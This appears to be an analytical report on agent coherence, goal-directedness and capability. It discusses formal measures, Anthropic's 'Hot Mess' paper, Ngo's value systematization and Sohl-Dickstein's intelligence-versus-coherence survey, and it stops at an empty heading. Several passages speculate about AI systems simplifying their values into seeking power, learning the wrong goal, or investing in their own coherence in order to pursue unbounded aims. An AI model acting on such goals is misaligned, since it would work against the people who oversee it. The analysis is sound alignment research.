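In her machine example, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades the membership to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Perhaps the assistant wanted that exact sequence of deals. But if it prefers its user to have more money, and can notice and correct the problem, it has a reason to change.

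Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to stay much as it was, only less conflicted. Suppose an agent will sometimes pay 15 blue balls for a red one and at other times sell a red one for 10. It loses 5 blue balls on each round trip. The natural correction is to settle on a price of about 12, not to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. An agent that stops wasting its resources also gets further with whatever it was already pursuing. For example, a company whose chief executives alternate between expanding into textiles and cutting everything outside the main business moves less far in either direction than it would under any one of them.

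This seems right for an agent with a few ordinary preferences, but an agent with no preferences has nothing to make consistent. AI Impacts therefore claims only that there is some pressure on agents that are already slightly goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong that pressure is. The correction may also leave an agent with far too many aims for anyone to predict its behavior from one simple goal. Someone who cares about forty things and decides exactly how much of one to trade for another will waste less, but describing their goals will still take forty entries.

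The reverse implication, from having a single goal to choosing consistently, comes closer to holding, but random errors can break it. If one utility function predicts every choice an agent makes, the choices are consistent. But if an agent with a single goal picks the better of two options only 90 per cent of the time, its pairwise choices among three options will form a circle 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The choices of an agent that flipped coins would form a circle 25 per cent of the time.

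### Restricting what the utility function can depend on

One way to block Shah's construction is to limit what counts as an outcome. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) and his work on caches both do this by counting only the final state of the world. The twitches then have no utility in themselves, and once again no utility function fits circular strict preferences.

However, an agent can meet this restriction without having a goal. For example, an agent could rank a million possible final states by a list of a million unrelated numbers, and each day choose the highest-ranked of the different handful it can reach. It would pass the test, but nobody could predict tomorrow's choice from a short description.

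Restricting preferences to final states also excludes too much. The traveller to Paris ends up at home with less money, so anyone who looks only at final states must call her holiday a mistake. People who want to win without cheating, or to keep a promise, also care about how an outcome came about.

Restricting an agent's preferences to outcomes is an assumption that needs its own support. Defenders of the older argument say that if developers grade a system on results, strategies that go in circles will score poorly, so training should weed out preferences for particular histories. That may be a good reason to expect machines to care about outcomes, but it is a different argument from the theorem, which only describes how an agent that already cares about outcomes would choose consistently.

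### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Shah relied on an intuitive notion of goal-directedness. A formal measure to replace it must explain why it is useful to say that a chess player "wants to win" but not that the twitching robot "wants to make exactly these twitches". Several attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

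*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input, while an agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will act to achieve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is simply to win, while its device description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the target".

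The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants one of the balloons and slips at some unknown rate. Each possible device reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules for responding to them.

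Suppose the triangle is already heading right across empty cells and makes nine more moves in that direction, straight towards the red balloon, with the other three behind it. By the paper's formulas, the agent hypothesis gives these moves a probability of about 1/40. This is the 1/4 probability that the red balloon is the goal, multiplied by the 1/10 probability of nine correct moves in a row when every slip rate is equally likely. The device hypothesis gives the same moves a probability of 1/220, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 85 per cent. If the route had turned corners, so that a device needed three separate rules and used each three times, the probability of the moves under the device hypothesis would fall to 1/8,000 and the probability of an agent would exceed 99 per cent.

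The method also allows an agent's goal to change. In one version, the probability that the agent switches goals at step t is 1/(t + 1), so a system that rarely changes goals can still count as an agent.

Whether an observer classifies a system as an agent or a device depends on how the observer penalises complexity. If the penalty ignores computing time, the observer can describe any agent as a device that contains a planner, for a fixed extra penalty. If the penalty counts computing time for devices but ignores the time agents spend planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on complicated goals to compensate. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that there may be no line between agents and non-agents for such a method to find, because a system generally has many acceptable interpretations.

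MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much better than chance an observer can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The assumption covers every level of competence. For each level, the observer uses the most random way of acting that does that well, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For one choice among n actions,

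MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where a is the action the agent takes in situation s, and p(a | s) is the predicted probability of that action, proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a in s). When β is 0, the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of the goal. For several choices, the observer adds up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse sits in the middle of a small grid, and cheese appears to its left or right with equal probability. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. The best β then predicts 80 per cent too, and with natural logarithms the average is

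0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69, the highest possible score here, and one that moves at random gets 0.

Doubling every utility leaves these scores unchanged. Under the simpler method of fixing β at 1, doubling would raise a perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. An agent gets 0 for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese still gets 0.69, because its behaviour can be predicted perfectly by reversing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could give such cases a negative sign, but keep the simpler version.

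The observer still has to decide which goals are simple enough to consider. A mouse that always runs left scores 0 for the goal of finding cheese and 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the left. If the candidates include a function like Shah's U for every possible policy, every agent with a fixed policy gets the highest score, including the twitching robot.

Scores are also hard to compare between agents of different capability, because the highest possible score rises with the number of choices. A mouse that makes ten separate choices like the first and gets 80 per cent right would score 1.93, well above a perfect mouse with one choice, but only 28 per cent of its maximum of 6.93. Dividing each score by its maximum prevents an agent from scoring higher just because it has more choices to make.

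Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto tried a different approach, which was to ask how much more often a policy would turn up among goal-seekers than by chance. They called the result coherence, although it is closer to goal-directedness:

C(policy) = P(policy | pick random rewards, then a policy that is best for them) / P(policy | pick a policy at random).

Each of their toy worlds had 10 states, with 4 actions available in each state. This gave 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies, which made the numerator hard to estimate directly. Instead, they generated 10,000 worlds, took the best policy in half of them and a random policy in the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the best policies from the random ones. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of being a goal-seeker's, C is 0.8/0.2 = 4. To favour simpler goals, they attached rewards to only some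 of the moves.

The classifier had no access to the rewards. Its most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stayed put, followed by the number of onward moves available along the policy's path. A neural network did no better than a much simpler statistical model. The team acknowledged that its uniform distributions were somewhat arbitrary and that the method is impractical for realistic systems.

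The follow-up, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, applied the idea to OpenAI Gym, a set of standard test environments. Its classifiers also agreed with the team's intuitions about policies unlike those in their training data. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since the measure was meant to replace intuitions about what looks goal-directed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also moves beyond the small grids that Orseau and colleagues used, and examines a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour. None of these measures can yet place a company, a person and a language model on one scale.

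### Behaviour that repeats and behaviour that varies

Cross-sample consistency does not imply that a system pursues goals. A rock dropped a hundred times does the same thing every time, but it has no goal. Consistency is therefore a poor proxy for goal pursuit, though it is much easier to measure.

An agent can also behave the same way every time and still have inconsistent preferences. AI Impacts describes an agent with circular preferences among an apple, a pear and a quince. A three-line program could have these preferences, and a hundred fresh copies of it would all make the same three swaps and each lose threepence.

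A noisy maximiser can reach its goal reliably without taking the same path each time. Suppose an agent wants to reach a red balloon 20 moves away and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. It will make the first 20 moves without a mistake in only about 12 per cent of runs, so its path will vary. But it corrects its mistakes and nearly always arrives. An observer who knows its goal can predict where it will end up, though not how it will get there. The agent will therefore look consistent if the experimenter compares destinations, but not if they compare paths.

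These cases matter for the dispute over error-incoherence because Anthropic connected variation between runs with the lack of a consistent objective. The noisy maximiser has one objective even though all its errors come from variation, and the fruit trader never varies but has no consistent objective. The measure may still be useful, but neither a high nor a low value shows whether a model has a consistent objective.

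Cross-sample consistency also differs from goal stability, because rerunning the same task doesn't change the context. The project leader who changes sides with her audience might do so in the same way every time. But if her actual goal is to please whoever is listening, that one simple goal is stable and predicts what she does in both meetings. In general, if a single goal predicts what an agent does in every context, the agent's goal is stable. Stability doesn't imply a single goal, however, since someone can keep the same dozen unrelated goals for life.

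### Parts, long tasks, beliefs and words

The well-run household with its dozen unrelated purposes has high integration and low goal-directedness. The thermostat has one aim but hardly any parts, so its goal-directedness owes almost nothing to good organisation. A clearer example of one aim with poor integration is a charity that exists only to hand out mosquito nets, where two teams deliver to the same village while the next village gets none. The charity's goal predicts what each team is trying to do, but sending one of them to the next village would protect more people.

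Integration is more closely connected to preference coherence. The company that scrapped laptops in one department and bought them in another was in effect valuing the same laptop at two prices. A company that made every improvement like moving those laptops between departments would remove many of its inconsistent trade-offs. But a company with perfectly consistent preferences can still miss such an improvement because nobody knows about the spare laptops.

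An agent with long-horizon coherence tends to be goal-directed for as long as a task lasts, because many of its steps can be predicted from the goal of finishing the task. This is only weak evidence that it has a goal beyond the task. A builder who completes every client's house may have no single aim across all of them. Having a single aim also doesn't guarantee that an agent can finish a long task, which takes memory and skill as well. Someone who wants only to finish writing a novel can still lose track of the plot in chapter three.

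Whether coherent choices imply coherent beliefs depends on which axioms the choices satisfy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't test the agent's own beliefs, but an agent whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms acts as if its beliefs obeyed the laws of probability. Coherent beliefs don't imply coherent choices, since the fruit trader could forecast the weather with flawless probabilities and still pay for a series of trades that ends with the original fruit.

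Say-do agreement doesn't follow from preference coherence either. The gym member's choices may all be consistent with one another while contradicting what he says. The converse also fails, because the fruit trader's words and actions match if it announces its circular preferences and then acts on them.

In the table, "implies" means that the definitions allow no exception, "tends to go with" means that the link is plausible in ordinary cases but can fail, and "independent" means that having the first property doesn't determine whether an agent has the second.

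| If an agent has | does it also have | Verdict | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference coherence over whole histories | goal-directedness? | independent | The twitching robot |
| More consistent preferences over ordinary outcomes than before | more goal-directedness? | tends to go with | The trader in red and blue balls; someone with forty values is an exception |
| Goal-directedness | preference coherence? | tends to go with | A noisy agent with one goal sometimes chooses in a circle |
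| Choices that satisfy Savage's axioms | probabilistic coherence, in the beliefs that its choices reveal? | implies | Savage's theorem |
| Probabilistic coherence | preference coherence? | independent | The fruit trader who forecasts well |
| Cross-sample consistency | goal-directedness? | independent | The rock; the noisy maximiser |
| Cross-sample consistency | preference coherence? | independent | The fruit trader |
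| Cross-sample consistency | goal stability? | independent | The project leader who changes sides the same way every time |
| One simple goal that predicts it in every context | goal stability? | implies | Follows from the definitions |
| Goal stability | goal-directedness? | independent | Someone with the same dozen goals for life |
| Integration | goal-directedness? | independent | The household; the charity with the mosquito nets |
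| Integration | preference coherence? | tends to go with | The scrapped laptops |
| Long-horizon coherence | goal-directedness during the task? | tends to go with | The builder |
| Goal-directedness | long-horizon coherence? | independent | The forgetful novelist |
| Preference coherence | say-do agreement? | independent | The gym member |

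## Arguments that coherence rises or falls with capability

The theorems on consistent choice do not involve capability. Predicting how an agent changes as it grows more capable therefore requires a process that changes it, such as natural selection, training, reflection or learning. Writers have proposed several such processes and disagree about whether they raise or lower coherence, but most of the disagreement is resolved by specifying which kind of coherence each process affects.

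### Selection against waste

*Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. One replicator turns A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Another reaches a situation by an unreliable route despite having a better one. A few happen never to double back. If some situation helps replicators copy themselves, those that reach it without going in circles will leave more copies.

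At this stage the wasteful replicators lose only by chance, when they run into a trap in their lifeless surroundings. Once consistent agents are common, they can seek out inconsistent ones and exploit them, as the dean did with the candidate who kept swapping contracts. The essay therefore predicts that the pressure toward consistency will increase.

This argument about preference coherence assumes that waste leaves an agent with fewer copies, that copies inherit reflexes, and that consistency takes few resources. A commenter challenged the last assumption with an example. One agent never makes an inconsistent step and takes 1 unit of time per step. Its rival takes 0.99 units but makes an inconsistent step 1 per cent of the time. If they race through n steps and one inconsistent step ruins the run, the rival wins with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 50.5 per cent at 68 steps and just under 50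 per cent at 69, so the rival is more likely to win any race of up to 68 steps.

The figure of 68 depends on giving the whole prize to whoever finishes first. If selection instead rewards runs completed per unit of time, the sloppy agent's rate is 0.99ⁿ/(0.99n) and the careful agent's is 1/n, so the sloppy agent is behind from two steps onward. The commenter granted that the calculation changes once a consistent agent can exploit the others, but such an agent has to evolve first.

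Selection can also favor wasteful traits. Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the 2023 survey on intelligence and coherence, points to the peacock's tail, which helps a male against his rivals but makes the species less fit. This loss comes from competition between peacocks, so each one's choices may still be perfectly consistent.

Selection does not remove an inconsistency that never puts an agent at a disadvantage, so the selection argument predicts consistency only in situations that a population often meets. It links consistency to capability only where the same selection produces both, so it gives no reason to expect more consistency from an agent that became more capable because someone gave it more memory.

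### Agents that repair their own conflicts

An agent might also remove its inconsistencies itself. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, where someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare, keeping most of the old intuitions only as means to it.

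According to Ngo, pressure toward simplicity competes with what he calls conservatism, the wish to keep one's existing values. Most people don't become utilitarians, and hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from one principle. But he thinks AI systems could simplify their values in a similar way, partly because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might end up valuing power over the world, which would make it much more goal-directed.

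A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would replace them with W. The agent might use W for quick calculations, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter suspected that people who make the switch have just lost track of which values were the ends and which was the means.

Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to keep as they are. His example uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. Someone may believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards that person, that it is wrong to push a person onto the tracks, and that using a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. Ngo thinks it is reasonable to assume that a highly capable mind can notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

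This gives the agent a reason to change something, but the change need not produce a simple goal. Another commenter pointed out that the agent could add an exception, so that one rule overrides the other in this kind of case. Chess experts similarly develop more detailed rules with more exceptions as they improve. The agent could also maximise a weighted sum of its values. Either method can make its preferences more consistent without reducing the number of values it has.

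Self-repair is therefore a better argument for preference coherence than for goal-directedness. Self-repair can also lower goal stability for a while. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is valuable only as a means, and starts lying whenever lying is more useful. An observer who compared this person's conduct before and after would find that the person's goals had changed.

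Ngo calls the idea speculative and says it might apply less to machines, because human brains have less room and less data than artificial networks, so people may need simple values more than AI systems do. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that values acquiring resources may come to value only money if it is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource.

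Sohl-Dickstein mostly argues that coherence falls as capability rises, but he accepts that sufficiently intelligent entities might reverse the trend by examining their own behaviour and making themselves more coherent. Perhaps people already do this when they found organisations with a mission. If so, a steady fall in coherence among less capable agents could be a poor guide to more capable ones.

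### Long chains of inference

The participant who called the premise of the Anthropic paper ridiculous also argued that long-horizon coherence should rise. To solve a new problem, an agent has to break it into problems it can already solve and then join the solutions. The further the answer is from what the agent knows, the longer it must keep its steps directed at the same question. On this view, hours of work and length of text are only stand-ins for that distance. Developers want systems that can solve such problems, so they train for it. Another commenter in the thread on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* added that the argument doesn't depend on how any existing AI system works, because a data centre full of geniuses would have to be good at pursuing long, complex goals together to get anything useful done.

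An agent's actions can stay directed at the same goals for a long time without any part of the agent supervising the whole. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky on arithmetic, where a long calculation ends in a true statement about numbers because each step preserves truth. He compares this to training an agent not to trade five apples for something, trade that for two oranges, and then trade the oranges for four apples. Each correction removes only one local fault, but together they can produce this long-term consistency.

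The main difficulty is noise. The Anthropic paper *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that many actions in the world can't be undone. A more capable agent therefore has to get better at both avoiding mistakes and catching them. Still, an agent that finishes long, unfamiliar tasks must have managed this somehow, so this argument that coherence rises with capability is the most secure of its kind.

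The argument doesn't show whether the remaining errors come mostly from bias or from variance. Training that halves both reduces error but can leave the balance between them about the same. Another commenter in the thread argued that error-incoherence should fall if a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers intended. A system that is very good at achieving its goal has no reason to act at random, except where randomising is the best strategy, so if it has the wrong goal, it will go wrong in the same way each time. The commenter's example is a game-playing agent that was meant to learn to fetch a coin but learned to travel to the right instead.

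A system that picked a new aim every day would keep undoing its own work, so it probably wouldn't be very capable. But the commenter also suggested that if a system's abilities fail in unfamiliar situations too, its errors there may be random or depend on irrelevant details. Error-incoherence could then stay high even as errors become rarer. Hägele and colleagues found some support for this in a toy experiment, where larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. However, the task had a single well-defined target, and it is unclear how far the result applies to systems with more complicated aims.

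### More parts, more skills and more projects

The simplest argument that coherence falls with capability is that more capable systems have more parts to coordinate. Sohl-Dickstein says that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and that making everything a system does serve one goal is an extremely strong constraint. He expects this constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. The infant with five possible actions has 10 pairs of actions that could conflict, while an agent with 1,000 possible actions has 499,500. If the agent's ability to coordinate grew only as fast as the number of actions, it would coordinate a much smaller share of the pairs, and its integration would fall.

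However, most pairs don't need to be coordinated. Being able to tie shoelaces, for example, hardly affects how well someone speaks Portuguese. If each of the 1,000 actions affected only ten others, there would be 5,000 links to manage, and that number would grow no faster than the number of actions. Whether integration falls therefore depends on how tightly the parts are connected and whether the agent's new abilities include better coordination.

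The student who learned a textbook superficially illustrates a different problem, that an agent can gain skills faster than it connects them. Suppose she starts with 100 mathematical results, all connected to one another. Each week she learns 10 more and connects 6. After ten weeks she knows 200 results and has connected 160, or 80 per cent. After a hundred weeks she has connected 700 out of 1,100, or 64 per cent. The share keeps falling but stays above 60 per cent, because she connects 6 results for every 10 she learns. For it to fall towards zero, the gap between those two rates would have to keep widening. If she stopped learning after week ten, she could clear the backlog of 40 in seven weeks.

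Learning can also connect what an agent already knows, though the commenter who gave the textbook example explicitly assumed that it didn't. Ngo's example, in the discussion of *Value systematization*, is the theory of evolution. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs, and the theory gave them a clearer concept. A biologist who learns it can explain more, and her older knowledge fits together better. So new knowledge can raise or lower integration, depending on what the agent learns and how.

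The person who made the Google remark also argued that a more capable agent has more chances to take up projects unrelated to its earlier ones, so one simple goal may predict less and less of what it does. This argument mainly concerns goal-directedness.

Ngo's process is the best reply to this, because a broader value can unite several projects. He suggests that a childhood desire to win games might grow into a desire for large-scale achievements. But this need not happen, since an agent can also keep all its projects and trade them off consistently, like the person with forty values. The commenter was open to capable agents eventually converging on a single project, but hadn't seen a good analysis that supported it.

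### The measure-zero argument

Hägele and colleagues also give a more mathematical reason to expect low goal-directedness. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, including a language model writing one word after another. Some dynamical systems optimise a fixed loss, meaning that they act to reduce one particular score. These form a set of measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, so a random draw would pick one with probability zero.

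This alone has nothing to do with capability. The paper adds that as models acquire broader abilities, they can be in more states and take more actions, so it becomes harder to make them act as optimisers.

In reply, RobertM quoted an answer written by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. The set of systems that produce grammatical English also has measure zero, and so does the set of systems that can do arithmetic. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to write a correct sentence. The argument fails because training isn't a random draw. It pushes a system towards behaviour that developers want, and a directed search can easily reach a set that a random draw would never hit.

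The word "exactly" is also a problem. A dart may have no chance of landing on the line but some chance of landing within a centimetre of it. Similarly, an agent that reduces its loss in nearly every situation is not a perfect optimiser, but it may be just as effective for most purposes. We can't infer how many systems come close to perfect optimisation from the size of the set of perfect optimisers.

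A weaker claim still holds, namely that developers shouldn't expect a system to act as an optimiser unless they put considerable effort into making it one. RobertM granted that this might be trivially true, but pointed out that the leading AI companies are making that effort.

Putting effort into training a model doesn't guarantee that it will have a fixed goal. Sohl-Dickstein observes that people use models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the target usually shifts during training because the system learns from outdated experience and alongside other models that are also changing. Such training may produce long-horizon coherence without giving the system a single goal that it pursues in every situation.

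### What a capable agent can afford

Even if integration does fall, a more capable agent may still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an agent can bring to bear on an objective is roughly a product:

effective capability = total capability × the fraction applied coherently.

If an agent has a capability of 100 and applies 80 per cent of it coherently, its effective capability is 80. If its capability grows to 1,000 and the fraction drops to 30 per cent, its effective capability is 300. The agent would be less effective than at the start only if the fraction dropped below 8 per cent. In general, effective capability rises as long as capability grows by a larger factor than the fraction shrinks.

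These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the two factors separately. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers could and should measure effective capability by experiment. Separating it into the two factors would be harder, because a benchmark score already reflects how well the agent applied its abilities.

The formula also leaves out what the agent does with the capability it doesn't apply coherently, which grows from 20 to 700 in the example. This capability may be wasted, but if it works against the rest, the effective capability is below 300. It may also do harm outside the agent, which is why Sohl-Dickstein compares the risks from incoherent AI to industrial accidents.

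A commenter in the thread on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that an agent might reasonably leave itself incoherent, because resolving its conflicts would use limited resources that it could use to get what it wants. If it can contain the damage from those conflicts, it may do better to leave them unresolved. Agent A could be less coherent than agent B but so much more intelligent that it permanently takes away B's power. The commenter suggested that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence, but claimed no evidence for this. Another comment in the thread makes a similar point with animals. A nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer with the worm as its neighbour.

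The calculation changes for an agent whose aims have no limit. Suppose the agent with a capability of 1,000 can stop all other work for a year and permanently raise its coherent fraction from 30 to 60 per cent. If it doesn't stop, it produces 300 units a year. If it does, it produces nothing in the first year and 600 in each year after that, so it has caught up by the end of the second year. A year's work that raised the fraction only from 30 to 33 per cent would take 11 years to pay for itself. More generally, if the repair takes T years and raises the fraction from c to c′, the agent comes out ahead after n years if

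n > c′T / (c′ − c).

An agent that wants only 300 units has no reason to make the repair, but one that wants as much as possible, for as long as possible, will eventually gain from any lasting improvement, and gains most by making it early. The commenter therefore expected agents with unbounded aims to invest heavily in their own coherence at the start. Such an agent might still delay the repair if it cared much less about later years, or if a rival could overtake it during the repair.

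### What depends on how the agent came about

Some of this applies to almost any agent. Resolving conflicts takes time that an agent could use for something else, so when its time is limited, it may be sensible to leave the small ones alone. An agent with more abilities also has more ways to combine them badly. And an agent can't finish a long task unless it keeps its steps directed at that task.

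Pressure from exploiters, by contrast, only affects agents that encounter them. *Agency and Coherence* points out that developers generally train AI models alone, on data that isn't designed to exploit them. Training still penalises some kinds of waste, and this weaker pressure may add up over enough time. But a system that had to compete for resources with other clever agents would be under more pressure to lose its circular preferences than an equally capable system that had only learned from text.

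Self-repair depends on what training rewards. Ngo suggests that developers might make a system's core values slow to change, because a system whose values shift is less reliable. They might also encourage simplicity, because it helps a system apply its skills to new tasks. Of two equally capable systems, one could therefore keep a long list of separate values while the other reduces them to a few.

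## A survey that ranked animals, people, organisations and models

The arguments about coherence and capability rely mostly on invented agents. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein tried to use real agents to test his hot mess theory of intelligence, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. No agreed measure of intelligence or coherence works for both a crow and a corporation, so he asked people to judge both qualities. He thought this was fair because the usual case for expecting a single-minded superintelligence relies on the same loose concepts.

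### How the survey worked

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each drew up a list, one of well-known machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people, and one of institutions such as companies and governments. The lists supplied 60 entities, including the ant, the oak tree, the language model GPT-3 and the US Congress.

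Five raters then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The intelligence raters were told to judge what each entity is capable of and to ignore, as far as possible, how well it uses its intelligence. One of them had also listed the organisms, which is probably why Hägele and colleagues count 15 subjects when they restate the design.

Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis. He shuffled the starting order for each rater, and nobody rated both properties, so no rater could make one ranking fit the other. He also had other people choose the entities. The person listing well-known people didn't want to name anyone generally considered stupid, so the people on that list ranged only from average to high intelligence.

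The coherence raters received three questions, which in paraphrase are these:

- How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to maximise one fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a set of goals that are consistent with one another?
- How far is it from being a hot mess that undermines itself?

Sohl-Dickstein presented these as different phrasings of a single question, hoping to make it less ambiguous, but an entity can do well on one and badly on another. The well-run household with a dozen unrelated purposes has goals that don't conflict, and it rarely undermines itself, but a rater who expects a utility function to be simple will say that no single one explains what the household does. A software company where everybody wants more users undermines itself if two teams keep reverting each other's changes, even though one goal explains what each team is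 trying to do.

In this report's terms, the question about a utility function is mostly about goal-directedness and goal stability, and the question about self-undermining behaviour is closer to integration. The question about consistent goals falls somewhere between them, since it allows an entity to have many goals as long as they fit together. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* expected the questions about utility and goals to make most raters picture something that wants one specific, well-defined thing. That would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google.

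### What the raters said

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's rank across the raters and plotted intelligence against coherence in separate charts for living creatures (including people), organisations and machine learning models. In each chart, the more intelligent one group of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. He gives no correlation coefficients in the text.

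The chart for living creatures combines people with other organisms, such as trees and apes, so it is little help in judging whether smarter people seem less coherent than other people. A reader who looked at the people separately found little support for the hypothesis. This is only weak evidence against it, because the list included no one of below-average intelligence, which makes any trend harder to see.

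When Sohl-Dickstein put all 60 entities on one chart, rated coherence fell as estimated intelligence rose in each of the three classes, but the trends were separate. Raters considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain this gap, since a gain in intelligence persists only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. If something similar is true of institutions, the longest-lasting ones should be more coherent than others of equal intelligence. He thinks this prediction would be worth testing.

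He also wonders whether organisations really are smarter or more coherent than individual people, perhaps because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

I wouldn't put much weight on the gaps between classes. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual person in intelligence, because organisations are made of people and there was no other obvious way to compare them. A reader of the published rankings reported that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. If the raters placed the models too low, a model would share its rank with creatures that are too simple to be a fair comparison. Simple creatures scored well on coherence, so the models would look less coherent by comparison than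 they should.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, even across classes, but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trends hold despite this disagreement, because the error bars on the average positions are small compared with the trends. But he also says the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the survey measured, since the raters may have understood the question differently.

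Averaging can't fix that problem. Suppose six raters sort five animals, A to E, which are in order of increasing intelligence. Three raters take coherence to mean simplicity and rank A as the most coherent, followed by B, C, D and E. The other three look for self-undermining behaviour and find no pattern, so each animal's average position among them is 3. The averages over all six raters are then

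2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.

Average ratings can show coherence falling steadily as intelligence rises even when half the raters saw no such trend. This may not have happened in the actual survey, but its averages alone can't rule it out.

### Why intelligent things might only look incoherent

Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that the result may arise because people see less purpose in behaviour they don't understand. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions because it is smarter. In that case, the survey partly measured the limits of the raters' understanding.

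A related objection is that simple reflexes look like the pursuit of a goal as long as the agent stays in its usual surroundings. An oak tree grows roots and leaves in ways that get it water and light, so it seems to pursue them. One commenter imagined putting the tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might learn to pull the lever, but the tree would not. The tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but a goal doesn't describe it well. The raters may have given higher ratings to simple behaviour, as the three raters in the example did.

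Mistakes are also easier to recognise when a more capable agent makes them. If someone leaves a window open on a cold day while the heating is on, we think they are working against themselves. A thermostat that keeps the heating on next to the same open window wastes just as much heat, but it doesn't look incoherent to us because it couldn't have closed the window.

Another commenter suggested that intelligent agents behave in more varied ways because they live in more varied environments, but this explanation seems weaker. Amoebas live nearly everywhere people do and in many places they don't, and ants live in a much wider range of places than sloths. However, people can do more things than these animals in the same environment. A larger repertoire can make an agent harder to predict from a simple description, even if everything it does serves its goals.

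The choice of entities could also have produced some of the trend. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated among organisations, with equal numbers in each of the following groups, and that an organisation needs at least one of the two qualities to become well known:

| Organisation | Becomes well known? |
|---|---|
| Intelligent and coherent | Yes |
| Intelligent and incoherent | Yes |
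| Unintelligent and coherent | Yes |
| Unintelligent and incoherent | No |

A commenter objected that the organisation rankings could mislead because they covered only well-known organisations. In the commenter's argument, only half of the intelligent well-known organisations are coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are. Someone who studied only these would conclude that intelligence makes organisations less coherent, even though the two are unrelated among organisations in general. The objection could also apply to the models and people, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. It is weaker for the animals and plants, which don't have to be successful institutions to come to mind.

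These objections explain how the trend could appear even if intelligent agents were no less coherent in any sense that matters, but they don't show that the trend is false. An agent with more abilities may well have more trouble coordinating them, and the raters may have noticed this. We can't tell from the survey whether this explanation or one of the others is right, because it recorded only the raters' opinions, not the entities' behaviour.

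### Coherence and harm

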